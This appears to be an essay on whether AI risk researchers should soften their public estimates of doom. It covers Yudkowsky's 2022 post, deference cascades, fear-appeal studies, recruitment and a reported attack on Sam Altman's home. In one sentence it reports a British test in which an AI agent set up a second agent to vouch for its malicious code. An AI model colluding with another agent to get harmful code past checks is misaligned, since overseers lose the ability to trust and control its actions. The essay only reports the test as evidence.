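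The questioner then asked whether to lie to keep everyone's spirits up. Yudkowsky answered that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. When a real opportunity came, they would have to ask for help from people they had deceived, who would have no reason to believe them. He admitted that speaking plainly might drive some people to act foolishly, but said that he had tried for a while not to panic anyone and that it hadn't particularly worked. He also did not recommend wailing of doom in the streets, because onlookers would then associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions.

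He published the post on April 1, under a title announcing that MIRI had a new "strategy". At the end, the questioner asks whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" Many readers were confused as well as distressed. Bensinger then posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He said that the only jokes were the title and that last answer, which half pretends that the rest is a joke. He described the "0%" figures as imprecise but the pessimism as sincere. He added that MIRI had not given up, and that it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's estimate or his way of coping with it. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post partly because he and Soares had come to think humanity was more likely to survive if the wider community talked much more candidly.

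Yudkowsky used the joke to offer a comforting falsehood to anyone who wanted one, at the end of a post against comforting falsehoods. He wrote that he wanted to leave an easy line of retreat for people who might otherwise panic, and his questioner takes it and goes away relieved. Few readers were likely to be fooled for long, but his colleague had to explain afterwards which parts he meant. One participant in that discussion reported that people across the field no longer understood what MIRI was about.

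### Whether a hopeful assumption leaks

A summary posted on LessWrong, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, gives the usual reason for expecting one false belief to produce others. Beliefs form a web of inferences, so a person who forces herself to believe something unlikely will go on to make poor predictions and silly decisions. The researcher might persuade herself that her technique for detecting deception in AI models will be ready in time. From that one forced belief, she would reasonably conclude that companies can safely train larger models, that a pause would do more harm than good, and that the student needn't hurry to change careers.

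This is plausible, but Yudkowsky and the summary assert it without testing it, and people do manage to act on assumptions they don't believe. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) gives an example from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind works out which cards could still save her and plays as if she will draw one of them, though she would refuse an even bet on winning. Ladish thinks people working on AI risk can do the same. A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so a researcher can reasonably work on one of them even if the others look unlikely.

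The bet is a useful check. If the researcher plans as though her technique will work, but still tells the colleague 57% and wouldn't stake her savings on the technique, the assumption has affected only her plans. If her estimate has dropped since she began the project and she can't say what she learned, the assumption has changed her beliefs too.

Commenters pointed out that the card game misleads because a Magic player knows what is in her deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity could survive AI. One warned that playing to the outs you can think of will *feel* like playing to your outs, even while you wreck the ones you haven't noticed. Another gave the example of a psychological warfare campaign against OpenAI, which would probably backfire but would look clever to someone who believed nothing else could work. So even an assumption that a person keeps under control can do harm if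 she forgets how much it leaves out. The danger seems greatest when someone has held an assumption about her own work for years, since she has the most reason to want it true and the fewest occasions to reconsider it.

### What deference does to a softened estimate

A researcher's private optimism matters less than its effect on colleagues who rely on her. In her talk *Will AI end everything?* (2023), Katja Grace encouraged people to make their own guess about doom before mixing it with other people's, or at least separately. One of her reasons was the risk of an information cascade, in which many people defer to others who are themselves deferring.

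An invented example shows how softening makes a cascade worse. Every researcher in a field privately puts the risk at 60% but publicly says 30% to keep the others' spirits up. Because they respect one another's judgment, each moves her private estimate halfway towards the public average, to 45%. She halves this too when she speaks publicly, and says 22.5%. In the next round, the same steps lower her private estimate to 34% and her public one to 17%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

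| Round | Private belief | Public statement | Private belief if she restarts from her own 60% each time | Public statement in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 45% | 22.5% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 34% | 17% | 41% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 13% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 3% | 2% | 40% | 20% |

The private estimate falls by a quarter in every round because each researcher treats the latest public average as new evidence, when it is only the group's previous belief cut in half. If she instead averages her original 60% with the current public figure each time, her estimate settles at 40%, which is still below what her own analysis supports. This is a practical reason to keep an inside view separate from an all-things-considered view. If everyone had said 60%, nobody's estimate would have changed.

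Similar convergence happens in the laboratory even when nobody softens their estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues repeatedly asked 144 students the same factual questions and let some of them see the others' answers. Those students' answers moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate, and they grew more confident. AI researchers, unlike the students, can exchange arguments as well as numbers, and they keep getting new evidence. Prominent estimates also haven't drifted towards zero as they do in the example. Hinton expects a disaster sooner than he used to, and Christiano's and Hubinger's 2026 warnings don't suggest that their colleagues had reassured them. If the loop exists in AI safety, other influences have outweighed it.

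Now suppose that everyone in the field knows about the halving. They double each figure they hear, so they take 30% to mean 60% and are not misled. The senator doesn't know to double it, so he still is misled. Colleagues will also misread an honest speaker. If she believes 30% and says so, they hear 60%. If she believes 60% and says so, doubling gives an impossible 120%, and they have to guess what she meant, so she can only tell them 60% by saying 30%.

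A real field would contain both people who soften their estimates and people who don't. Suppose everyone believes the risk is 60%, but half of them say 30% in public, so the public average is 45%. A listener who knows this, but can't tell who is softening, might multiply every estimate by 4/3 to bring the average back to 60%. He would then think the softeners believe 40% and the honest speakers believe 80%, and he would be wrong about all of them. This is what Yudkowsky meant when he wrote that lies from good people would make the words of good people meaningless. The same problem arises even if only a minority soften their estimates.

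Researchers can also distort the pool of published estimates by withholding their own. In *Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong writer imagines stating a p(doom) in public and having an opponent use it to portray the writer as a maniac, willing to play Russian roulette with everyone's lives. The writer decided to politely decline to give a number, at least until the different things people mean by doom had been explained. If five researchers are at 60% and five at 10%, their average is 35%, but if three of the more worried ones decline to answer, the average of the rest is 24%. Anyone deferring to the published numbers will then be too optimistic, even though every published number is sincere and those who openly declined deceived nobody.

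Zack Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) uses a coin to show how much this kind of filtering can matter. The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. A reporter who never says anything false flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, so three heads make the odds 8 to 1. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails. The listener therefore can't tell which conclusion the report supports without knowing how the reporter decides what to mention.

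A field that publicizes its encouraging results and keeps quiet about the rest is like this reporter. If the colleague knows about the habit, he can correct for it, as he could with the coin, but only if he also knows roughly how many discouraging results there were. The people who could tell him that are the ones trying to keep him cheerful.

### Whether wrong estimates lead to worse plans

A wrong p(doom) often changes decisions less than one might expect. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has written about his unease with high estimates, put the chance of doom by 2070 at around 10%, but thought the difference between that and much higher numbers didn't matter much in practice. At 10%, he would worry slightly more about risks other than AI than at a higher estimate, and he would favor bunkers more because they protect against many kinds of disaster. A student choosing a career would probably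 make the same choice at 17% as at 60%, since either would make AI one of the most dangerous things in their lifetime.

The difference matters more for costly measures. Governments might reasonably reject a worldwide halt to AI development at 2% and accept it at 60%, so by the tenth round of the example they would choose a different policy from the one the researchers' own analysis supports.

Optimism about a particular scheme does more harm than too low a p(doom). If the researcher believes her technique has a 40% chance of working and the true figure is 1%, she may spend ten years on it, recruit the student to it, and tell the senator that a solution is coming, even if her p(doom) is exactly right. Yudkowsky's case is strongest here, but this is also where a little overconfidence can help the group. If every researcher judged all the approaches correctly, they might all choose the one that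 looked best and leave nobody working on a less promising one that happened to be right. People who overrate their own ideas spread out over more approaches. But whoever decides which projects get money and when to stop them still needs unsoftened estimates.

### Pressure towards higher estimates

Sempere also described a pressure towards pessimism. A small, clever community had spent years producing arguments that AI would be catastrophic, he wrote, and no comparable community had spent as long looking for arguments against. People who find the idea absurd usually leave. Those who stay become expert in it and can answer each newcomer's objection separately, so they seem to win every debate even if the objections are strong when taken together. Members of his forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where believers know the standard objections far better than unbelievers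 know the replies.

He also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, tended to raise their estimates afterwards. He suspected that leading figures there treated short timelines and high risk as the rational view, which gave newcomers a social reason to be convinced. He thought, from his experience of a rationality camp for young people, that spending a long time away from their usual surroundings makes people more receptive to unusual ideas, whether true or false.

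Grace said something similar about the arguments, though not about social pressure. She thought that people who wanted to explain why AI is risky had probably collected most of the familiar arguments, and that few of these people had been trying to check whether AI might be safe. She added that she was probably biased the other way, since she would rather conclude that things are fine. Her own total that morning was 19%. She has also suspected AI risk thinkers of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, so that economic pressure to build dangerous AI becomes irresistible and a delay that can't last forever counts as no delay.

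Bensinger replied to Sempere that the pressure to accept AI risk was real but weaker than the pressure to dismiss it in the rest of society, where the idea of AIs overthrowing humanity sounds too much like science fiction to take seriously. He had needed time, and other people to talk to, before he could weigh the idea without reflexively dismissing it. He also thought the selection of arguments mattered less as the field aged, because the thousandth new argument changes less than the tenth. He readily accepted that if Sempere had felt pushed to accept the risk, Sempere was probably right about his own experience.

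The Bay Area pattern fits both accounts. People there might raise their estimates because everyone around them has a high one, or because they hear good arguments at length for the first time. Sempere suggested the better test of making predictions about AI progress and seeing whose way of thinking got them right. This would show who understands AI's capabilities better, though not directly who is right about extinction.

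Deference can also inflate the estimates people state. In a comment on Sempere's post, an employee of 80,000 Hours, an organization that helps people choose careers with a large social impact, described deferring "at a discount" to experts with high estimates and ending up near 5% partly for that reason. The commenter added that this probably gave the experts a reason to state more and more extreme numbers. An expert who believes 40% and expects listeners to halve her number can say 80% so that they settle on 40%. Once listeners notice, they discount more heavily, and they take an honest 40% to mean 20% or less. Another commenter also doubted the 5% figure. He thought it was so common because people used it to mean "can't rule it out", while hardly anybody offered 0.1%.

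The two pressures may affect the same people in different settings. A skeptic who writes as titotal commented under Muehlhauser's reply to Yudkowsky that effective altruists who privately suspected AI risk was nonsense often said diplomatically that it was worryingly possible. Another commenter replied that both things could be true, with skeptics softening their views among effective altruists and believers softening theirs outside. In that case the average of public statements might be about right, but the range would be too narrow, and a newcomer would think the field agreed far more than it does.

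Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested that some of the alarm about AI comes from distress that has little to do with AI. On his account, some people carry an old pain that they can't recognize as their own, so they see it in the state of the world. When they meet, they confirm one another's horror, which feels comforting but doesn't relieve the pain, so each description has to be worse than the last. He compared this talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. He did not claim to know that this was happening, and he accepted that the danger from AI was real. One response to his post added that pessimism can be convenient too, because believing the world is ending gives people an excuse to skip their chores. A person can thus adopt a gloomy assumption for comfort and reason from it, as Yudkowsky feared people would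 do with a hopeful one.

Valentine proposed that if January 2028 felt basically the same as 2025, people should seriously reconsider the focus on doom. The first reply disputed the date, because most people with short timelines expected the critical period to come around 2032 to 2037, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Valentine answered that his question was what one would expect to see if distress was driving the estimates. Rising alarm can't settle that, because we would expect it both if his theory were right and if the danger were real. Events are better evidence than moods because they don't depend on how anyone feels. In the British test Christiano described, for example, an AI agent set up a second agent to vouch for its malicious code.

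### Beliefs that help make themselves true

Yudkowsky treats beliefs about survival as descriptions of a fixed situation, but some beliefs affect whether they come true. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the philosopher William James describes a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. If the climber trusts himself, he will jump well and probably make it, but if he doubts himself, he may hesitate until he is exhausted, and fall. James concluded that in such cases it is wise to believe what one needs to believe.

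Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), makes a similar criticism of people who regard doom as inevitable, a view he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He rejects the argument that training will reliably make powerful AI seek power, but thinks misalignment is a real though unproven risk. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

Bensinger replied that this misrepresented MIRI. Amodei had also written that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially was "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI is simple, the technology is enormously valuable, and nobody could make authoritarian countries comply. Bensinger thought such despair about cooperation between the United States and China was a much more classic case of a self-fulfilling belief.

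He seems to be right about which belief is more exposed. Believing he can make the leap helps James's climber jump better, but it doesn't narrow the gap. Similarly, confidence in alignment research can keep people working, but an AI's behavior doesn't depend on how hopeful its developers felt. With a treaty, other people's doubts are part of the obstacle. Suppose two governments will each sign only if they think the other is at least 50% likely to sign. If both start at 40%, neither signs and both doubts prove correct. If both start at 60%, both sign. The head of a leading AI company affects those starting points when he says that nobody will stop.

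That doesn't make Amodei's belief false. An international ban would still need inspectors, chip controls and penalties that work, and confidence can't supply them. Bensinger himself said a ban looked hard but maybe doable. At least by MIRI's account, Amodei's charge also doesn't apply to most people with high estimates, who campaign for a halt because they think people can still change the outcome.

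The researcher can report a belief of this kind without inflating it. She puts the chance of doom at 70% without a treaty and 5% with one. Neither estimate depends much on anyone's confidence, but her 20% chance of a treaty does. She can tell the senator that it is 20% partly because each government expects the others to refuse, and that it would rise if his own government announced it was willing to sign. He would then learn that he can help change the odds, which he wouldn't learn if she cheerfully said 60%.

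### The same scrutiny for high and low estimates

During the argument over whether the 2022 post was a joke, Bensinger objected to what he saw as a demand that people meet a higher standard for sharing a high p(doom) than a low one. He wrote that both are factual claims about the world and that an ideal reasoner would examine them equally hard. The other participant replied that he had never wanted a double standard. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain what had made him more pessimistic, which is a fair thing to ask of anyone whose estimate changes a lot in either direction.

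The double standard does turn up elsewhere. A LessWrong commenter complained about a skeptical essay that gave reasons why estimates of AI risk might be too high but none why they might be too low. The essay argued that governments should prefer policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and the commenter asked why it didn't add "even if the risk is high". If nobody can know the probability of doom, that doesn't justify acting as if it were 0.1% any more than it justifies acting as if it were 50%.

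Two claims can deserve equal scrutiny without being equally likely at the start. Valentine's parents had lived through warnings that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would end civilization, and they shrugged at each new warning. Failed warnings are some reason to doubt later ones, but they are weaker evidence against extinction than against other disasters, because nobody would be left to remember a correct prediction of extinction.

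Yudkowsky cut a plan's apparent 40% chance of success to nothing because novel, complicated projects go wrong in ways their designers didn't foresee. He noted that an engineer's mistake about a rocket usually causes an explosion and seldom a longer flight. But an AI takeover would also be a novel, complicated project. A commenter under Sempere's post pointed out that the AI would need, among other things, materials, a laboratory, designs that worked without much testing, and a power supply that humans couldn't cut. If a safety plan deserves a steep discount for such reasons, so does a takeover plan, unless the AI would be so much better at planning than its opponents that the usual troubles wouldn't stop it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be, but a listener who doubts that has no reason to apply the discount to only one side.

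## Whether hearing high estimates demoralizes newcomers

Softening might still be justified, even if it distorts shared beliefs, if plain estimates drive people away. The student who asks the researcher how bad things are could hear "57%", decide that nothing he does will matter, and go to law school. Or he could join the field, sleep badly for two years and quit. People who favor softening worry about both outcomes. Their argument assumes that hearing a high estimate from someone he respects makes the student less likely to join or stay, or harms him, compared with hearing a lower estimate from the same person.

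Learning that AI might kill everyone is upsetting at any probability, so softening an estimate can prevent only the extra upset of hearing 57% instead of, say, 15%. That difference is hard to assess because most of the evidence concerns reactions to the subject as a whole.

Distress and lost effort also don't always go together. One student may cry over the estimate and then work harder than before. Another may calmly conclude that the cause is lost and leave the field. A third may be frightened into working every weekend until he burns out. Distress therefore doesn't show that a student worked less, though harm to him matters even if he does excellent work.

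### Reactions to the April 2022 post

Hundreds of comments on Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" show how its readers, most of whom respected him, reacted. One wrote that the post "literally brought me to tears" and asked for guidance on coping. The same reader guessed, without data, that such thoughts hurt 10–40% of AI researchers "pretty badly". Another compared Yudkowsky to an anime hero announcing that there is no hope, and ended by saying they were going drinking. A third couldn't see how the post would make anyone happier or more productive, and asked its upvoters to explain why they had upvoted it.

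Other readers had the opposite reaction. One said the post and a technical report on an unsolved alignment problem had together shown that nobody knew what to do, which "finally convinced" them to try to solve alignment. Another reported the same experience and said they had decided to reorient their life. A third said that no longer pretending things would work out was like noticing their feet on the ground, and that they found more creativity and even more fun that way.

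Some of the complaints had little to do with the estimate. The angriest commenter set the odds aside and rejected the goal of dying with dignity, because they would not fight as hard for it. Another commenter's brother refused to worry about AI because he thought Yudkowsky was an alarmist with a cult-like community around him. The brother wasn't demoralized, since he had never believed the warning.

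The comments show that both reactions occur, but not how common either is. Readers who gave up on AI safety that week had little reason to come back and say so, and readers who were unmoved had little reason to comment. Nobody checked whether the converts kept to the decisions they announced. Upvotes are no better as evidence, because people upvoted the post for agreeing with it, for its candor, and in one case because they couldn't give Yudkowsky a hug. The post also combined a near-zero chance of survival with a mournful title and a confusing joke, so we can't attribute the tears to the number. Even if we could, the reaction might not carry over to a 57% chance of doom, which leaves far more to work for.

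The most serious testimony in the discussion came from a member of Scientist Rebellion, a climate protest group, who said some activists there had become so suicidally depressed that they could not act. The group came to see this as a primary threat to its work and responded with trainings and events on staying sane, which the member said were working. It also found that people did not need optimism to act. If that is right, a movement can protect its members from despair without giving them a lower estimate of the risk.

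### Surveys of people already doing the work

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people in fields such as existential risk, AI safety and animal welfare. Clearer Thinking recruited them with an open invitation to describe the psychological challenges of such work and what helped. The survey was anonymous, took 5 to 15 minutes, and was also open to people who had left those fields. Presenting the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg said that between 60 and 110 people had answered, depending on the question. Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the episode, puts the number at about 80.

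| Challenge | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent chose six challenges from the list. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 52% said the challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

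That 45% is weak support for the morale argument, because people who are struggling are more likely to answer an invitation to describe their struggles. Even if the 80 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. Greenberg gave no breakdown by cause or by p(doom), so we can't tell whether people with high estimates were worse off than people with low ones, or than people who work on factory farming. The figure is also ordinary for insecure research jobs. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns.

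The most common complaints don't fit people who have given up. One respondent explained that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so the feeling of having done enough "almost never arrives". Someone who thinks this believes his work matters, perhaps too much. Softening estimates might help with hopelessness, which about 23 of 80 people reported, though that answer also covered depression from any cause. It would do less for guilt, because a person who can't take a weekend off when the probability that AI kills everyone is 57% probably couldn't take one off at 15% either.

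Rodriguez noticed that some respondents became less anxious once they started working on the problem. They found doing something, even something small, more bearable than just dreading it. A couple complained that the survey had no option to say that the work had improved their mental health, and one of them said the work had largely resolved a feeling of hopelessness. These reports are encouraging, but people whose anxiety got worse may have left the field and never seen the survey invitation, and calmer people may find it easier to start.

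Rodriguez also remembered feeling elated when she first came to believe in existential risks, because she had learned something important and could work on it. Greenberg thought this was common. He said people like having special knowledge about the fate of the world, and that it can give them a purpose and a community. A high estimate can therefore attract recruits as well as repel them, partly for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

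Recruitment figures don't suggest that the field is frightening everyone off. MATS, a fellowship program that trains AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently only 4–7%. It reports that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety. In one group of 18 that it tracked, three were unemployed five months after their fellowship extensions ended, which MATS blamed partly on a shortage of positions. These figures don't show how many people would have applied if prominent researchers had sounded more cheerful, and the AI boom attracts applicants for other reasons. But as long as good applicants outnumber jobs, the field loses less when an honest estimate deters someone, unless such estimates mainly deter the best applicants.

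A fellowship program could test directly whether high estimates demoralize newcomers. It could randomly assign prospective applicants to hear the same career talk from one of two researchers, one who puts the risk at 10% and one who puts it at 60%, so that neither has to misstate her view. It could then count how many people in each group apply and how many are still working on AI safety two years later.

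### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since at least 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students lectures on dental hygiene that varied in gruesome detail. The mildest lecture changed the students' habits most. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions they identified. Frightened people may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or avoid the threat by forgetting it or denying that it matters.

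A later theory, the extended parallel process model, is meant to predict when people react this way. As *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* explains, a person who takes in a threat may try to control either the danger or the fear, depending largely on whether he thinks he can do something that would work. A smoker who believes he can quit will try to, while one who believes he can't may decide that the warnings are exaggerated. On this theory, a student who hears only "57%" is more likely to shut the subject out than one who also hears what he could do about it.

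The broadest test of such theories is a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, which covered 248 separate samples from 127 papers, with 27,372 participants in total. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, so the typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message told people they could do something effective, and when it recommended doing something once instead of repeatedly. The team found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

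The theory seems right that a feasible response helps, but the averages did not show that fear without one makes people worse at dealing with the danger. Not everybody accepts those averages. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, on childhood vaccination, accepts the meta-analysis but warns that backfiring may be more likely when people feel unable to follow the advice. It also cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which parents who saw pictures of sick children became more likely to say that vaccines cause autism.

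Attitudes are also easier to change than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behavior. In that study, adding a frightening element to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

The same gap appeared in a much larger climate experiment. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes how 258 researchers tested 11 short, expert-proposed interventions on 59,508 eligible participants in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the effects on belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort. To measure effort, the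 researchers offered participants a tedious number-checking task that paid for planting real trees. Gloomy material meant to provoke negative emotions raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, the largest effect on any of the four measures. None of the 11 interventions got people to do more of the tedious task, and several got them to do less.

Neither body of research applies neatly to the student. Most of the health studies concern a danger to the person who hears the message, with a remedy he can adopt himself, such as a vaccine. The student has no such remedy against superintelligence. He can choose a career, donate or write to a senator, but none of these will protect him if everyone else does nothing. This makes the theory's prediction about helplessness more relevant to him and the reassuring average less relevant.

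The climate study is a closer match to the problem, because one person's effort won't stop climate change either. Its results suggest that alarming talk about AI may lead more people to post about AI than to become alignment researchers. But the participants were members of the public who read something during a single online session. Whether they did a dull task a few minutes later is weak evidence of how someone would respond after asking an expert a question and thinking about the answer for months. The study also used emotional material, whereas a researcher can give a student an estimate calmly. Gloomy language and high probabilities often occur together, and neither line of research separates their effects.

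### What a recruit is entitled to know

Even if the evidence had shown that softened estimates reliably produced more recruits who stayed longer, the researcher would have a reason to tell the student 57%, because he is about to commit years of his life based on what she says.

Rodriguez listed decisions that people working on existential risk find hard, including whether to have children, how much to save for retirement, and whether to take a job they don't enjoy. The student could reasonably make any of these decisions differently if he thought the risk was 57% rather than 15%. If the researcher tells him 15% to keep him cheerful, she influences those decisions as well as the one she cared about. He is also likely to hear colleagues' estimates once he works in the field, and he will then learn both the bad news and that the person who recruited him hid it. Softening the estimate mostly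 delays the shock until after he has given something up.

Exaggerating is wrong for the same reason. If a recruiter believes 10% but says 50% so that a medical student will drop out and join her, he loses the chance to weigh a career in which he would probably help patients against one in which he might help with AI. Recruiters may find this easier to excuse than softening, because the cause is good and the higher number makes it sound urgent. But he has as much right to hear the 10% estimate as the first student has to hear the 57% one, and he would have as much reason to feel cheated.

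Newcomers need more than an accurate p(doom). A recruit who hears "57%" may assume that the field is desperate for people and will find him a place, but a prominent fellowship rejects more than nine in ten applicants. The researcher who gives him the estimate should tell him that too. She should also tell him that her estimate would be 5% with a treaty, since that affects whether he studies machine learning or international law.

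A newcomer is entitled to know a researcher's estimate, but she doesn't have to press it on him. If he asks what a typical working day is like, she can describe one without adding that humanity will probably die. If he is visibly struggling, he may prefer to talk about the estimate another day, and she can ask him. She can choose when and how to bring it up, and he can still find out what she thinks whenever he wants to.

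### Whether a high estimate is an information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His 2011 paper sorts these hazards by how the information is passed on and by the kind of harm it does, and several of its categories fit this dispute.

| Bostrom's category | What he means by it | Example in this dispute |
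|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific facts are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus | None, since a p(doom) tells nobody how to build anything |
| Attention hazard | Drawing attention to an idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already known | Warnings that AI could become enormously powerful make some people want to build it |
| Evocation hazard | The manner of presentation sets off harmful states of mind | The title "Death with Dignity" |
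| Disappointment hazard | Bad news makes people unhappy | The reader in tears |
| Ideological hazard | A true idea combines with a person's other beliefs and leads him to do harm | Someone concludes from the danger that he should attack AI developers |

The attention hazard has probably already done some damage. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had this effect by arguing for years that the technology would be immensely powerful, and a lower p(doom) might have made it even more attractive.

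Calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to hide it. Bostrom allowed that the best policy might be an unyielding commitment to free speech and inquiry, but he wanted people to recognize that even this policy has drawbacks. A biologist can withhold a virus's genetic sequence without deceiving anybody, because everyone knows she is withholding it. A softened estimate, though, works only if the listener doesn't know it has been softened. The hazards in the table that come closest to justifying concealment are therefore better reasons for declining to answer, or for choosing a less gloomy title, than for softening an estimate to 15%.

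### The fear of desperate acts

If people believe that a few companies are about to kill everyone, some of them may turn to violence. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself in 2022. He argued that hopelessness ought to make people safer to be around, because someone who breaks his ethical principles to save a world that will almost certainly end anyway gets nothing in return. One commenter in the discussion disagreed, and thought that people should adopt unethical strategies if these improved the odds even slightly.

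The 2022 answer is weakest for people with middling estimates. The researcher thinks humanity has a 43% chance of survival, so she can't say that nothing would make a difference. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) gives an argument against violence that doesn't depend on the odds. It argues that if one executive, researcher or company disappeared, others would take over the work, and the chips would go to a competitor. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the lives. A ban could work only if it applied everywhere, which would require laws and treaties. Movements that turn to violence lose the sympathy of the public and of the politicians who would have to pass those laws and treaties. Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however certain the diagnosis was.

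The researcher's own figures support him. If an attack discredited the people asking for a treaty and cut the chance of getting one from 20% to 10%, her estimate of doom would rise from 57% to 63.5% (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 5%). But an argument from consequences persuades only people who follow it to the end, and someone in a crisis may not. She should also say that attacking people is wrong, which doesn't depend on the calculation.

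The fear became concrete on April 10, 2026, when someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters about an hour later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to the authorities, he was carrying a document in which he wrote of his plan to kill Altman and of humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. The case was still open in July, when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health had emerged at a hearing.

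In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Tan called the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology and described the suspect as a PauseAI member. PauseAI disputes this. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says the man had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, also condemned the attack. Fortune (2026) noted that hostility to AI extends far beyond people who fear extinction. It also reported that police arrested two more people two days later, after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, though it was unclear whether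 Altman was the target.

If the allegations are true, belief in extinction was part of this man's stated motive, and it would be evasive to say that warnings about AI had nothing to do with it. But "predictable" is too strong a word for a single case in which the suspect's mental health is still in question, when millions of people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody.

It is also hard to see how softening the estimate would have helped. A person inclined to violence needs only the idea that AI companies may kill everyone, which he can get from a bestselling book or the evening news. Hearing an expert say 15% instead of 57% is unlikely to deter him. Keeping the idea from him would require everyone to stop mentioning extinction, which would also keep it from the senator. A speaker can, however, change whether the danger sounds inevitable and whether a few individuals sound like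 the only obstacle to safety. The researcher believes neither, so she can deny both without changing her estimate.

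## Ways to stay motivated without changing the estimate

The researcher believes that doom is 57% likely, and on some mornings that makes it hard to start work. Yudkowsky warned that talking yourself into a lower number would damage your other beliefs and mislead your colleagues. She could instead keep the number and change what she is trying to achieve, or how she feels while trying. If either works, neither she nor the student has to choose between morale and honesty.

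*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes someone who wants humanity to survive but thinks nothing she does has a decent chance of achieving it. She may give up and lie in bed, or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. To avoid that, she can change her psychology, her beliefs or her goals. The summary recommends changing her psychology if she can, but warns that this is usually very hard. Many people instead come to believe that their work makes survival likely. Yudkowsky considered this self-deception and proposed changing the goal.

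### Counting success in log odds

Yudkowsky thought people lose motivation when doubling humanity's chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He told them to aim instead for "dignity", which he measured by the log odds of survival. Giving up would lower the log odds, so it would be undignified by his definition, even though "dying with dignity" sounds like resignation.

A 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. Doubling the odds makes them 2 to 99, which is a chance of 2/101, or just under 2%. In general, doubling the odds turns a chance *p* into 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Each doubling raises the base-2 logarithm of the odds by one, which Yudkowsky called one bit of dignity. A person can earn a bit however low the starting chance is, but how much that bit adds to the chance of survival varies a great deal with the starting chance.

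| Chance of survival | Odds | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 43% | 43 to 57 | 60.1% | 17.1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

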